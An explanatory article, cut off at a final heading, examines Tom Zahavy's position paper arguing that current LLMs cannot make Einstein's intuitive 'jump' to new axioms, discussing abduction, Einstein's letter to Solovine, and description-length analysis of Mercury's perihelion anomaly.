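# Tom Zahavy's "LLMs can't jump": can AI make the leap to a new scientific theory?

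## The paper and its argument in outline

"LLMs can't jump" is a 2026 position paper by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on whether artificial intelligence can invent a fundamentally new scientific theory. The paper deals with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and ChatGPT. Its test case is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. Zahavy (2026) asks whether a modern AI with only the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented that theory, and answers that current LLMs could not.

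The "jump" comes from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. The physicist leaps by intuition from experience to axioms, then deduces from them statements that can be checked against experience. An axiom here is a founding principle of a theory, assumed rather than derived. Zahavy argues that LLMs can do the deduction but have no way to make the leap.

### How the paper came about

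The preprint is dated 27 January 2026, and Zahavy deposited it the next day in the PhilSci Archive, an open repository for the philosophy of science. In July it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field, which ran from 6 to 11 July in Seoul according to Google Research's *Google at ICML 2026* (2026). It is a position paper, a type for which ICML has a separate track. Position papers argue for a view and need not report experiments, and this one reports none.

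The conference entry, *Position: LLMs can't jump*, repeats the preprint's abstract word for word. Zahavy is the preprint's only author, and *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), a later paper on the same question, also credits the argument to him alone. Some listings also name Oliver Nash, a colleague at DeepMind, as an author, and an author's note at the end of the preprint explains the connection.

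By that account, Zahavy's interest began around 2020 with two books by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, *The Emperor's New Mind* and *Shadows of the Mind*. He was especially struck by Penrose's claim that logic, not new measurement, led to relativity. In 2024, while working on AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, he kept a running document on computational creativity. Nash noticed a comment there about Penrose and supplied a detailed timeline and historical background, which grew into the paper. The paper was also prompted by an interview in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, ranked scientific invention as the highest form of creativity.

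Zahavy says he is not offering a new reading of Einstein. He has a bachelor's degree in physics and electrical engineering, but his doctorate and career are in AI. His account of the phases of Einstein's work follows the historian and philosopher of science John Norton, so a reader can accept the history as standard and still dispute what it implies for machines.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

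The argument rests on a classification by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who sorted inferences by what they start from and what they conclude. Each inference involves a rule, which is a general statement; a case, which is a particular circumstance; and a result, which is what someone observes. Peirce illustrated these with a bag of beans, an example that Squishy Computer's *LLMs for theory-building* repeats. The rule is that all the beans in this bag are white, the case is that these beans come from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white.

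- Deduction goes from rule and case to result. Someone who knows that the bag holds only white beans takes out a handful, and concludes before looking that the handful is white. If the premises are true, the conclusion has to be.
- Induction goes from case and result to rule. Someone draws one handful after another from the bag, finds only white beans, and infers that all the beans in it are white. The next handful could refute this.
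- Abduction goes from rule and result to case. Someone finds white beans on the table beside a bag known to hold only white beans, and supposes that they came from it. That would explain them, though they may have come from the shop.

In programming, Zahavy writes, deduction is running a program to see its output, and induction is writing a function that passes a set of tests.

The bean example fits Einstein poorly in one respect, because its rule is already known and abduction supplies a case, whereas Einstein needed a new rule. Zahavy's definition allows for this by adding, in brackets, that abduction may also infer "a new Rule", and the whole argument depends on that addition. Once abduction can yield a rule, it produces the same type of output as induction, and the two differ in the evidence they start from. Induction generalises over many cases, while abduction, as Zahavy uses the word,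 invents a cause for a single surprising one. That is a difference of degree as much as of kind, so people can disagree about whether a given discovery came from induction or abduction.

Abduction also has an easier and a harder form. The easier form, selective abduction, is choosing the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. The harder form, for Zahavy's purposes, is manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for forming new hypotheses by acting on things or on models of things. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that Zahavy thinks LLMs can do selective abduction and denies only that they can invent a cause that no existing language describes. The January preprint discusses manipulative abduction but never draws this contrast. It also lacks the example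 of Archimedes in the bath, which The Decoder reports too. The contrast and the example were probably added in the conference version.

If so, the revision fixed a weakness. The abstract, which is the same in both versions, says that generative AI has no mechanism for abduction. That is hard to defend when these systems can propose a diagnosis from a list of symptoms. The preprint was already less sweeping in its details. It describes ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles where the solver must infer a hidden rule from two to five examples, as a test of abduction that leaves out only the physical, manipulative part. The claim worth testing is therefore the narrower one, that LLMs cannot form founding principles that nobody has yet found the words for.

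### What training does, and what a revolution is

An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the network is given some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. The training program compares this prediction with the word that follows and computes an error. It then works out which small change to each number would reduce the error (this direction is the gradient), makes those changes, and repeats the process over trillions of words. Developers usually train the model further on feedback, such as human ratings or automatic checks of whether an answer is right. At each stage, the model learns from an error signal, a measured gap between what it produced and what it should have produced, and it doesn't change if there is no gap.

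Zahavy applies the same picture to science. When a theory's predictions don't match the observations, the error gives a learning system a reason to revise the theory. Newton's theory of gravity had so little error that a system driven by it would have had almost no reason to replace the theory. But this argument shifts between two kinds of error. An LLM is trained on errors in predicting text, which have nothing directly to do with the positions of planets. For an LLM trained on the physics of 1907, Einstein's dissatisfaction with Newton would have been more text to predict. The point about missing error signals therefore applies most directly to programs that fit theories to measurements. For LLMs, Zahavy needs a further reason, which he finds in their lack of contact with the physical world.

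The change from Newton's physics to Einstein's is a standard example of what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a scientific revolution. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn distinguished revolutions from normal science, in which researchers solve puzzles inside a paradigm, a shared framework of theory, methods and model solutions. Researchers mostly set aside anomalies, the results that don't fit the paradigm, but when enough serious ones accumulate, they lose confidence in it and the field enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a new paradigm replaces the old one. It changes which questions make sense and what the basic terms mean. For example, "mass" in Einstein's physics does not mean quite what it meant in Newton's.

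Zahavy writes of paradigms without citing Kuhn. He finds no crisis in the observations of gravity before Einstein, which departs from Kuhn's usual sequence. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Kuhn did not require a crisis to start from a failed measurement of the thing the new theory explains. Kuhn also remarked that the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit did not help create the crisis that general relativity ended.

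### The argument step by step

Put as premises, the paper's case runs as follows.

1. General relativity did not come from data. Newton's theory agreed with measurement to high precision, and astronomers blamed the one known misfit, in the orbit of Mercury, on an undiscovered planet. The most famous confirmation of Einstein's theory, the bending of starlight by the Sun, came only in 1919. Induction had too little to work on.
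2. Nobody can deduce axioms within a theory, because deduction starts from them.
3. A third kind of inference must therefore have supplied the axioms, and this was abduction.
4. Einstein's abduction worked by simulating physical experience. He imagined an observer in free fall, and a physicist inside an accelerating elevator, and arrived at the equivalence principle: within a small region, the effects of gravity cannot be told apart from those of acceleration.
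5. LLMs cannot do this. They manipulate the language of physics without access to the things it describes.
6. World models might make it possible. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, and the paper has in mind the type in which an agent can act and see the consequences.

The paper argues for abduction by eliminating the alternatives, so the argument is only as good as its list of them. Zahavy weakens one of the exclusions by granting that Einstein's reason for starting the search was largely deductive. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, which fit poorly with electromagnetism, by then a theory of continuous fields. Zahavy even calls proposing a field theory of gravity on the model of electromagnetism a deduction. That leaves abduction to explain the choice of principle that resolved the conflict, which is still a large step, but a smaller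 one than going from no data to a new theory of spacetime.

Calling the missing step abduction does not explain how it works. The paper relies on the simulation premise to explain that, and the premise draws on one physicist's most celebrated idea. If Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining a bodily experience, then simulation is one way to reach a new principle. The conclusion that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of the jump requires the stronger claim that simulation is the only way.

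Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, disputes this step. He accepts that a body can be a sufficient route to a scientific hypothesis but denies that it is a necessary one, and he points out that a single counterexample would refute a universal "cannot". He adds that if defenders of the thesis mean only that scientific concepts go back historically to people with bodies, there is nothing left to dispute, because LLMs already train on what those people wrote. However, the position Farmer attacks is somewhat stricter than Zahavy's. Farmer argues against the need for continuous physical contact with the world during reasoning, whereas Zahavy would accept a good enough simulator.

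### What the paper concedes and how far it reaches

Despite its blunt title, the paper concedes a lot to AI. Zahavy thinks that an LLM given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, including its prediction for Mercury's orbit. By trying different subsets of the axioms, it might also find and discard the mistaken assumption that delayed Einstein for two years. An AI searching the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have noticed that a constant speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time, much as a program flags faulty code. Zahavy reserves for humans the founding principles and the judgement that this problem deserved years of work when no one had set it as a task.

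Zahavy's conclusion is also limited to "current" LLMs, and his evidence about AI comes from systems of 2024 and 2025. Calling LLMs "structurally incapable" is a different claim, since a structural limit should persist despite more training and computing power. Zahavy does not separate the two claims. One new model could overturn the claim about current systems, while the structural claim would need an argument that no amount of text can convey what a simulation conveys.

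He limits the remedy to the physical sciences, which study the material world. In mathematics, he suggests, the counterpart of sense experience may be the landscape of formal systems, and the goals may be generality or economy. He applies the diagnosis more widely. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) points out that Zahavy calls the need for the jump universal and says only the type of simulation varies. A mathematical discovery by an LLM is therefore relevant to whether LLMs can jump, though it cannot show whether physics needs a world model.

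### The headlines

The press found the paper about six months after the preprint, once the conference was over. Atlantico's *DeepMind et l'abduction manquante* (2026), from 28 July, is among the earliest reports. Its headline gives the view as Google DeepMind's own and its introduction speaks of researchers in the plural, although the paper has one author. On 2 August the Serbian news aggregator Naslovi.net carried *Google DeepMind* (2026), a headline that continues, in translation, "LLMs will never reach human genius". Three days later the French site Numerama published Imperatrice (2026), *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*, under a page title announcing that AI is incapable of producing anything new. Readers of Chinese could check such claims against the source from 7 August, when the site Huxiu ran a full translation with commentary by 冷眸 (2026), *把爱因斯坦的知识喂给大模型，它能发明相对论吗？*

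The preprint credits AI with new results, so "nothing new" is wrong as a summary. It cites Aristotle, an AI system that produced verified solutions to open research questions, and praises AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind program that improves algorithms by trial and selection. In Kuhn's terms, these results belong to normal science, while Zahavy's denial concerns revolutions. "Never" is wrong too. Zahavy hopes that interactive simulations will turn the jump into "a reproducible algorithmic process", whereas Penrose, in the books that set Zahavy thinking, argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. Atlantico's headline is at least right on this point, since it includes the word *encore*, meaning that AI does not yet have what it takes.

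## Einstein's letter to Maurice Solovine: the cycle of discovery

Zahavy takes his picture of discovery from a letter that Einstein wrote to his old friend Maurice Solovine on 7 May 1952. They had met in Bern in 1902, when Einstein was a poorly paid patent examiner and Solovine answered his advertisement for private lessons. The lessons soon gave way to reading and discussion (Norton 2020, *Philosophy in Einstein's Science*), and they formed a club with Conrad Habicht called the Olympia Academy. Fifty years later Solovine was translating Einstein's work into French and still asking him philosophical questions.

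The letter begins with world government. Einstein then turns to "the epistemological question". He thinks Solovine has misunderstood him on it, probably because Einstein expressed himself badly, so he draws a diagram and explains it in four numbered points.

### The diagram

1. E stands for the immediate experiences of the senses, which are simply given. Einstein draws them as a horizontal line along the bottom.
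2. A, at the top, is the system of axioms. A curved line rises to it from E. The axioms rest on experience psychologically, but no logical path leads to them from experience, only an intuitive connection.
3. S, S′ and S″, below A, are particular statements that the physicist deduces from the axioms. This is the only part of the circuit that Einstein calls logical.
4. Dotted lines run from these statements back down to E, where the physicist tests them. This step also lies outside logic, because concepts and experiences are different sorts of thing.

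Batard (2019) notes in *An "anti-system" ontology of quantum physics* that the axioms of special relativity include the principle of relativity and the constancy of the speed of light. The equivalence of mass and energy is one of the statements deduced from them.

The historian of science Gerald Holton, whose essay *Constructing a Theory: Einstein's Model* (1979) made the diagram well known, called the curved line J, for jump, and the whole circuit EJASE. Einstein doesn't use the label J in his explanation. Zahavy illustrates his paper with an AI-generated version of the drawing in which the axiom symbols are garbled. He finds this an ironic sign of how hard the jump is to automate, though it shows only that an image generator failed to copy some labels.

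Translations of the letter differ on important points. The English edition of Einstein's *Letters to Solovine* describes the intuitive link from E to A as always "re-turning", which is hard to make sense of. Holton's translation, which Batard reprints, has "subject to revocation". This means that the physicist accepts the axioms provisionally and may have to withdraw them. The English edition also calls the link from S to E "much less certain" than the link from A to E. That must be backwards, because Einstein goes on to say that logic would not help people understand reality unless they could connect concepts to experience with a high degree of certainty.

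### The two gaps in the logic

Einstein had explained the gap between E and A more concretely in a 1925 lecture in Argentina, printed in 2009 as *Unpublished opening lecture for the course on the theory of relativity*. He concluded that experience is "the judge, but not the generator of fundamental laws". His example was the law that the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. A physicist can deduce it from Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move, but only by also assuming that force is proportional to acceleration. Einstein called this principle, logically considered, "a free statement". The observations did not force anyone to adopt it, and general relativity later had to modify it.

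The other gap, between S and E, is easier to overlook. Einstein's example in the letter is the notion "dog" and the corresponding experiences. People who see brown fur and hear barking recognise a dog, and they are nearly always right, but their recognition is not a deduction.

In physics this step can be much harder. Lazarovici and Reichert (2022), in *The Point of Primitive Ontology*, draw on Einstein's model to criticise versions of quantum mechanics that describe only a wave function, a mathematical object defined on a space of roughly 10^80 dimensions. It is far from obvious how a statement about such an object relates to a pointer on a dial. The connection is easier to make in a theory of particles in ordinary space, where a pointer-shaped cluster of particles can stand for the pointer without further explanation. Einstein went further in a 1926 conversation with Werner Heisenberg,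 one of the founders of quantum mechanics, when he said that only the theory decides what one can observe. If so, the axioms partly determine what counts as a test of them, and E is not a neutral check.

### Einstein's other statements on method

In the letter, Einstein summed up a view he had held for more than thirty years. In his 1918 address for Max Planck's sixtieth birthday, he said that no logical path leads to the elementary laws and that only intuition, resting on a sympathetic understanding of experience, can reach them. (The quotation in Cornelis de Waal's *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein* (2016) has "systematic" instead of "sympathetic", but Einstein's German word was *Einfühlung*, feeling one's way into something.) He added that in practice the world of phenomena nevertheless determines a single theoretical system.

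Einstein was more cautious in a newspaper article on induction and deduction in December 1919. He thought that a change in fundamental assumptions required an intuitive grasp of regularities, even though science might seem to advance from individual facts to increasingly general laws. The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 7* concludes that nobody can ever prove such assumptions true, since another set might fit the same evidence.

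Einstein put this more strongly in his 1933 Herbert Spencer lecture at Oxford, published as *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (1934), where he called the basic concepts and laws of physics free inventions of the human mind. He said that Newton had still believed he could derive his own concepts and laws from experience. "Free" here means that logic does not compel the choice of concepts and laws, not that any choice will do. In *Physics and Reality* (1936), Einstein compared the physicist to someone solving a well-designed word puzzle, who may propose any word even though only one fits throughout.

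None of this explains how the physicist finds the word. *The construction of Electromagnetism* (2019) objects to a similar passage from 1940 because "intuition" there means "elements removed from rational control". To explain the jump, Holton proposed that scientists bring to it long-held preferences, which he called themata. Einstein's included unity, symmetry, economy of assumptions and a liking for continuous fields over separate particles. These preferences narrow the choice of axioms before any testing begins, but two physicists who share them can still choose different axioms.

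### Is the jump an abduction?

The word "abduction" is Zahavy's, not Einstein's. It at first seems to contradict the letter, because Peirce considered abduction a form of logic and Einstein said that no logical path existed. De Waal, a philosopher who works on Peirce, resolves the conflict by pointing out that Einstein counted only deduction and induction as logical. If abduction is a third kind of inference, Einstein's "intuition" could be an instance of it.

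Peirce's best-known statement of abduction, from 1903, has three lines:

- The surprising fact C is observed.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- Hence there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This schema fits Einstein's case better than the bag of beans does, because A can be anything, including a new law. Here C is the fact that all bodies fall with the same acceleration, whatever they are made of, and A is the equivalence principle, the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. If A is true, we should expect everything to fall alike, just as loose objects in an accelerating vehicle all appear to move backwards together. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. But the inference depends on finding C surprising, and few physicists had thought it needed explaining, although they had known it since Galileo.

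In 1958 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Peirce's claim that abduction is the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. The hypothesis A already appears in the second line of Peirce's schema. Anyone who can write that line has already thought of A, so the inference cannot be where A came from. The schema describes how someone adopts a hypothesis as worth testing, but not how anyone invents it. In the example above, Einstein's whole achievement was thinking of the equivalence principle, which the second line already contains.

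Peirce acknowledged this in the same 1903 lectures, granting that nobody can conjecture A by abduction until its entire content is present in that premise. Many of his readers have therefore adopted a more modest interpretation, in which abduction is the logic of deciding which guesses deserve attention. Such a logic is useful, but it doesn't help Zahavy, who needs abduction to be the act of inventing the hypothesis.

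Another reply is that the guess and the recognition that it would explain C arrive together. Peirce wrote that the abductive suggestion comes like a flash, and on this view the schema lists in order what happened all at once. De Waal similarly suggests that deliberate abduction is a special case of something people do constantly and mostly unconsciously whenever they make sense of what they perceive. A physicist who gets an idea while playing the violin may therefore still have reasoned his way to it. This reply counts invention as part of abduction but doesn't explain how it happens.

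Peirce thought such guesses succeed as often as they do because the human mind developed under the laws of nature and so has an instinct for guessing them. De Waal uses this to answer a puzzle that Einstein had put to Solovine five weeks before the diagram, in a letter now available as *On the Rational Order of the World* (1952). Einstein thought it a miracle that the world is orderly enough for a theory like Newton's to work. On Peirce's account this is less of a miracle, because that same order produced the mind that does the guessing.

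De Waal concedes that the instinct may be less reliable far from everyday experience, which is where relativity lies. An LLM's lack of ancestors who had to catch food or avoid falling may therefore support Zahavy's case less than it seems to. De Waal replies that a faculty formed over the whole history of life probably reflects the inner logic of the world. That is a lot to expect of natural selection, since nothing in that history rewarded correct guesses about how light bends near the Sun. He also holds that an abduction is justified entirely by how well its products succeed, whatever the method behind them. By that standard, a good hypothesis from an LLM would be as justified as one from Einstein.

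Frankfurt's objection therefore leads back to the narrower version of Zahavy's claim. An LLM that is given a hypothesis and judges that it would explain a surprising fact has already completed Peirce's schema, so Zahavy has to show that LLMs cannot come up with the hypothesis themselves.

### What Zahavy adds to the letter

Zahavy bases that claim on embodied simulation, the imagined experience of falling or accelerating. This is his largest addition to the letter, where Einstein describes this step only as "intuitive" and "psychological". E in the diagram stands for actual sense experiences, whereas Einstein's falling observer was imaginary. The thought experiment therefore belongs somewhere along the curved line, but Einstein doesn't explain in the letter what happens there.

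The letter does support the more general view that axioms depend on experience without following from it. Zahavy also quotes Einstein's autobiographical notes, where Einstein writes that concepts get their meaning only through their connection with sense experiences. This is the best evidence in Einstein's own words that a system without senses would lack something. But the passage is about what gives a concept meaning, whoever thought of it, and doesn't explain how people arrive at new concepts.

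The lack of a logical path from experience to axioms does not rule out a machine making the jump. An LLM's choice of the next word does not follow logically from its training text, which is compatible with many continuations. Einstein's own example of a link outside logic is the one between "dog" and the sight of a dog, which image-recognition programs learned to make years ago from labelled photographs. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025), which also quotes the letter, calls it a truism that nobody can derive theories from experience "in any logical or algorithmic way". This rules out only derivation, so Zahavy can still hope to turn the jump into an algorithm. A program could propose axioms that it had not derived, which could then be tested against experience.

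Einstein's other statements fit poorly with the emphasis on the body. *The method as directive* (van Dongen, 2013) reports that Einstein said in the Spencer lecture that one can find the gravitational field equations by looking for the mathematically simplest equations that a Riemannian metric (the quantity that describes the geometry of curved spacetime) can satisfy. That search is mathematical and doesn't use the elevator thought experiment. According to *Man does metaphysics as he breathes*, John Norton, whose history Zahavy follows, treats the lecture as a reliable account of Einstein's path to the equations, while Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn consider it a later reconstruction.

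Zahavy could reasonably answer that the lecture is about the field equations, and that the equivalence principle came years earlier. Einstein also spent his last decades following the mathematical method, and it did not produce another theory like general relativity. In the letter of March 1952 he was pleased to have found something that fixed the equations of his new unified field theory "a priori". In 1953 he admitted to Solovine that mathematical difficulties kept him from comparing the theory with the facts, and that perhaps no one would ever know whether it was true. His career is thus some evidence that formal simplicity is a poor guide without a physical idea to start from, but not that the physical idea has to come from a simulated sensation.

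Zahavy loosens that requirement near the end of his paper. He lists Kepler's Neoplatonic belief that the Sun is central and the anger behind Marx's analysis of capital among the intuitions that have driven revolutions. He also suggests that an inventing machine may need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured. These are much closer to Holton's themata than to the feeling of falling. A language model might well pick up a Neoplatonic preference from reading, as Kepler partly did.

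### Human judgement at each step

In November 2026, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) used the same diagram in *The Socratic PAUSE* to ask where research with AI still needs human judgment. They kept the jump, the deduction and the test, and added an arrow for induction, from experience to regularities (R). Beside each arrow they listed questions that an accountable person must answer, whether a researcher or a machine made the contribution.

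Their worry is almost the opposite of Zahavy's. They argue that AI now contributes at every arrow and produces ideas much faster than anyone can check them. They cite his claim that LLMs cannot make the jump but call this limit debated, because Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes research hypotheses, has made predictions that laboratories later confirmed. They call the buildup of unchecked contributions verification debt. For instance, a speculative mechanism becomes the reason for choosing a measurement, and a preliminary result becomes the first sentence of an abstract.

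The remedy is a checkpoint before any important decision. The researcher states the claim precisely, challenges it, identifies its assumptions and alternatives, examines the evidence, and then records a judgement to accept, revise, reject or defer. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose ways to evaluate this routine but report no trial of it, so whether it improves research is unknown.

Their version of the diagram also changes what E means. Einstein used it for immediate sense experience, but they use it for "observations, measurements and data", which a computer can hold as easily as a person can. This redefinition gives an AI system the starting point of the cycle and so removes much of Zahavy's objection. Einstein's fourth point still applies, because someone has to decide whether a deduced statement and a set of readings are about the same thing, and he thought logic could not settle this.

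## Mercury's orbit and the planet Vulcan: can compressing data produce a new theory?

If experience can enter Einstein's cycle as recorded data, a program might reach the axioms by looking for a shorter way to write the data down. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, argues that scientific discovery consists of this kind of compression. Zahavy considers this the prevailing view of discovery in machine learning, and he offers general relativity as a counterexample.

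### Discovery as compression

Any regularity in a set of observations lets us store them in less space. A table of the positions of falling apples may contain thousands of numbers, but a short program containing Newton's law of gravity can regenerate it from a few starting values and a list of small corrections. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats the compressed version as an explanation of the data and reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large reduction in size. Newton's law is his main example. He adds that Einstein's theory allowed further compression because it compactly explained many deviations from Newton's predictions.

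Statisticians have a formula for this trade-off, the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. For data D, the best theory T is the one with the smallest total

L(T) + L(D | T)

Here L(T) is the length of the theory in bits, and L(D | T) is the number of bits needed to describe the data to someone who already has the theory. A crude theory is short but leaves a long list of corrections, while one that records every observation needs no corrections but is as long as the original table.

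Schmidhuber builds a curious agent on this idea. The agent stores everything it observes, keeps trying to compress the store, and earns a reward in proportion to the bits it saves. Because the reward is for progress, the agent loses interest in a dark room, which it can already predict, and in a screen of white noise, which it can never learn to predict. It chooses its own actions, as a scientist chooses experiments, and favours those likely to reveal regularities it can still learn. Zahavy classes the theory as induction, which slightly understates it, because an agent that chooses its experiments does more than generalise from data it is given.

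In terms of compression, Zahavy's objection about the missing error signal is that by 1907 the data could be compressed almost no further. He thinks a compression program might have explained even Mercury's orbit with an extra planet rather than with curved spacetime. Mercury is a good test of this argument because the numbers are available.

### How large the anomaly was

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and the point nearest the Sun, the perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb published the standard analysis in 1895. He calculated that the perihelion advances about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) and that the gravity of the other planets accounts for about 534 of them, leaving 41 that nobody could explain. The modern value for this remainder is 43, which is also what general relativity predicts.

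This error is small compared with Mercury's total motion. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, which is 538 million arcseconds, and the unexplained part is roughly 8 parts in 100 million of that. It amounts to less than a hundredth of an arcsecond per week, so it would barely affect the score of a program judged on predicting Mercury's next position.

Newcomb, however, put the uncertainty of his result at about 2 arcseconds, and the gap was 20 times that. Astronomers of the period often quoted a "probable error", which is about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If Newcomb did so here, the gap is still 13 standard deviations, too large to be due to chance. So Zahavy is right that Newton's error was close to zero, but wrong if he means that the data contained no statistically significant signal. The signal was tiny but unmistakable, because the effect accumulates and astronomers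 had been observing Mercury for two centuries.

### The price of a planet and the price of a geometry

The description length formula shows how many bits a theory could save by explaining such a signal. In an efficient code, an event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record, so less probable observations take more bits. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an observation takes about 0.72 × (d/σ)² more bits to record when a theory's prediction is off by d than when it is exact. For Newcomb's 41.24 arcseconds, with an error of 2.09, the difference is about 280 bits if 2.09 is a standard deviation, or about 130 if it is a probable error. No new theory could have saved more than that on Mercury's perihelion.

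Newton's theory saved far more. An angle recorded to the nearest arcsecond takes about 20 bits when nothing predicts it, and about three when a theory predicts it to within a few arcseconds. Over ten thousand observations, the saving is around 170,000 bits. If a discovery is an unusually large saving, general relativity barely qualified as one in 1915. Schmidhuber refers to "many" unexplained deviations, which is accurate for the theory now, after a century of further measurements, but in 1915 Mercury's was essentially the only one.

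An addition to the theory would compress the data only if it took fewer than those 280 bits to describe. The bit counts below are rough estimates, but their ranking is fairly reliable.

- **A bare correction.** The instruction "add 41 arcseconds a century to Mercury's perihelion" costs perhaps 20 bits. It explains nothing and is the cheapest option of all.
- **A different exponent.** In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed that gravity weakens with the distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. If the exponent is 2 + δ, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by δ/2 of a full turn in each revolution, so an anomaly of 8 parts in 100 million requires a δ of 16 parts in 100 million. This costs little more than the bare correction.
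- **A new planet.** A program that computes orbits already has a table of planets, and Vulcan is one more row in it: a mass and six numbers for the orbit. At ten bits each, that makes 70 bits.
- **A new geometry.** Einstein's field equations, together with the rule for how bodies fall, take about forty symbols, or some 200 bits. But this is the price for someone who already has the mathematics of curved spaces. Anyone else must also pay for the definitions, which fill pages, and 280 bits is about the information in 280 letters of English.

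On Mercury alone, then, Zahavy is right. A compressing program would have patched Newton, and probably with something duller than a planet.

Finally, the length of a theory depends on what the learner already knows. Changing the language used to write theories changes their length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually ignore because the savings are so much larger. Here the total possible saving is only 280 bits, so the choice of language can decide the result. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a systematic calculus for curved spaces by 1900. An LLM trained on the scientific literature of 1907 would have had this calculus available, an advantage over Einstein, who did not learn it until 1912.

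### Neptune, Vulcan and the other patches

Adding a planet also had the better record. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the spot. A few numbers describing the new planet accounted for decades of discrepancies. It was reasonable for Le Verrier to try the same thing when he announced Mercury's anomaly in 1859 (Zahavy's date of 1845 is too early). He first suggested a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported a black dot crossing the Sun, and the hypothetical planet was named Vulcan.

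Astronomers inferred Neptune and Vulcan in the same way, and it took further observation, not any rule of reasoning available in 1859, to show which inference was correct. Vulcan should have been visible during eclipses or in transit across the Sun, but decades of searching produced only a few sightings that nobody could repeat. Failed searches also count as data in the formula. Each one lengthens L(D | T) for a theory that includes Vulcan, until adding the planet no longer keeps the total description short.

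Astronomers were willing to alter Newton's law when an observation seemed to require it, although Zahavy writes that scientists were too confident in Newton's laws to question them. Newcomb, the leading authority on planetary motion, provisionally adopted Hall's exponent in 1895. It failed a few years later, when Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's orbit left no room for so large a change. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger attributed the anomaly instead to the dust that reflects sunlight as the zodiacal light. Many astronomers accepted this, and it was the main rival explanation by the time Einstein took up gravity. Zahavy's main point still holds, because none of these astronomers tried a different idea of space and time.

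On Christmas Eve 1907, Einstein wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he was working on a relativistic treatment of gravity and hoped to explain the changes in Mercury's perihelion, but had not yet succeeded. He was therefore trying to explain the anomaly within weeks of arriving at the equivalence principle, although Zahavy says it was not considered important enough to be a target. As far as anyone knows, the anomaly did not suggest the principle to him, but it gave him a number that a finished theory should produce.

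### Was there no crisis?

Measurements gave physicists little reason to doubt Newton's theory of gravity, but after 1905 it conflicted with special relativity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts everywhere at the same instant. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous, so "the same instant" has no single meaning. Newton's law could not be right as it stood, however well it fitted the planets' orbits.

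Physicists noticed the clash between Newton's gravity and field theory at once. In 1905 Henri Poincaré sketched a law in which gravity travels at the speed of light, and Hermann Minkowski offered another version in 1908. Max Abraham and Gustav Mie published their own theories before the First World War. Zahavy acknowledges the clash but calls it a weak signal, which an LLM would struggle to act on because nothing required a replacement for Newton's theory. The number of physicists looking for a replacement suggests that specialists found the signal strong enough to act on.

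The simplest serious candidate came from the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström in 1912. Newton's equation for the gravitational potential φ produced by matter of density ρ is

∇²φ = 4πGρ

It contains no time, which is why changes spread instantly. Nordström supplied the missing term:

∇²φ − (1/c²) ∂²φ/∂t² = 4πGρ

With a few added symbols, changes in φ travel at c, the speed of light, and the theory no longer conflicts with special relativity. In 1913, partly in response to Einstein's criticisms, Nordström revised the theory to respect the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. The revised theory predicts that the Sun does not bend starlight and that Mercury's perihelion moves backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century. That makes the anomaly slightly worse, though astronomers could still attribute it to dust around the Sun.

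This example supports Zahavy's argument more than the claim that there was no crisis. The conflict between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory gave everyone a reason to abandon that theory, but it did not point to Einstein's. Given the evidence in 1914, Nordström's theory plus Seeliger's dust was probably the shorter description, so a program that minimised description length would have selected it. Observations of the bending of light did not clearly favour Einstein's theory until the 1919 eclipse.

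Nordström's case also poses a difficulty for Zahavy's argument. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that Nordström's revised theory could be written as a theory of curved spacetime, of a restricted kind in which gravity rescales all lengths and times together. Nordström had set out to repair an equation in flat spacetime, and some years of making the repair consistent led to curvature, though by then he had Einstein's help and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was a requirement. A system good at finding and fixing inconsistencies might therefore have got further toward curved spacetime than Zahavy allows.

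### Michelson, Morley and the magnet

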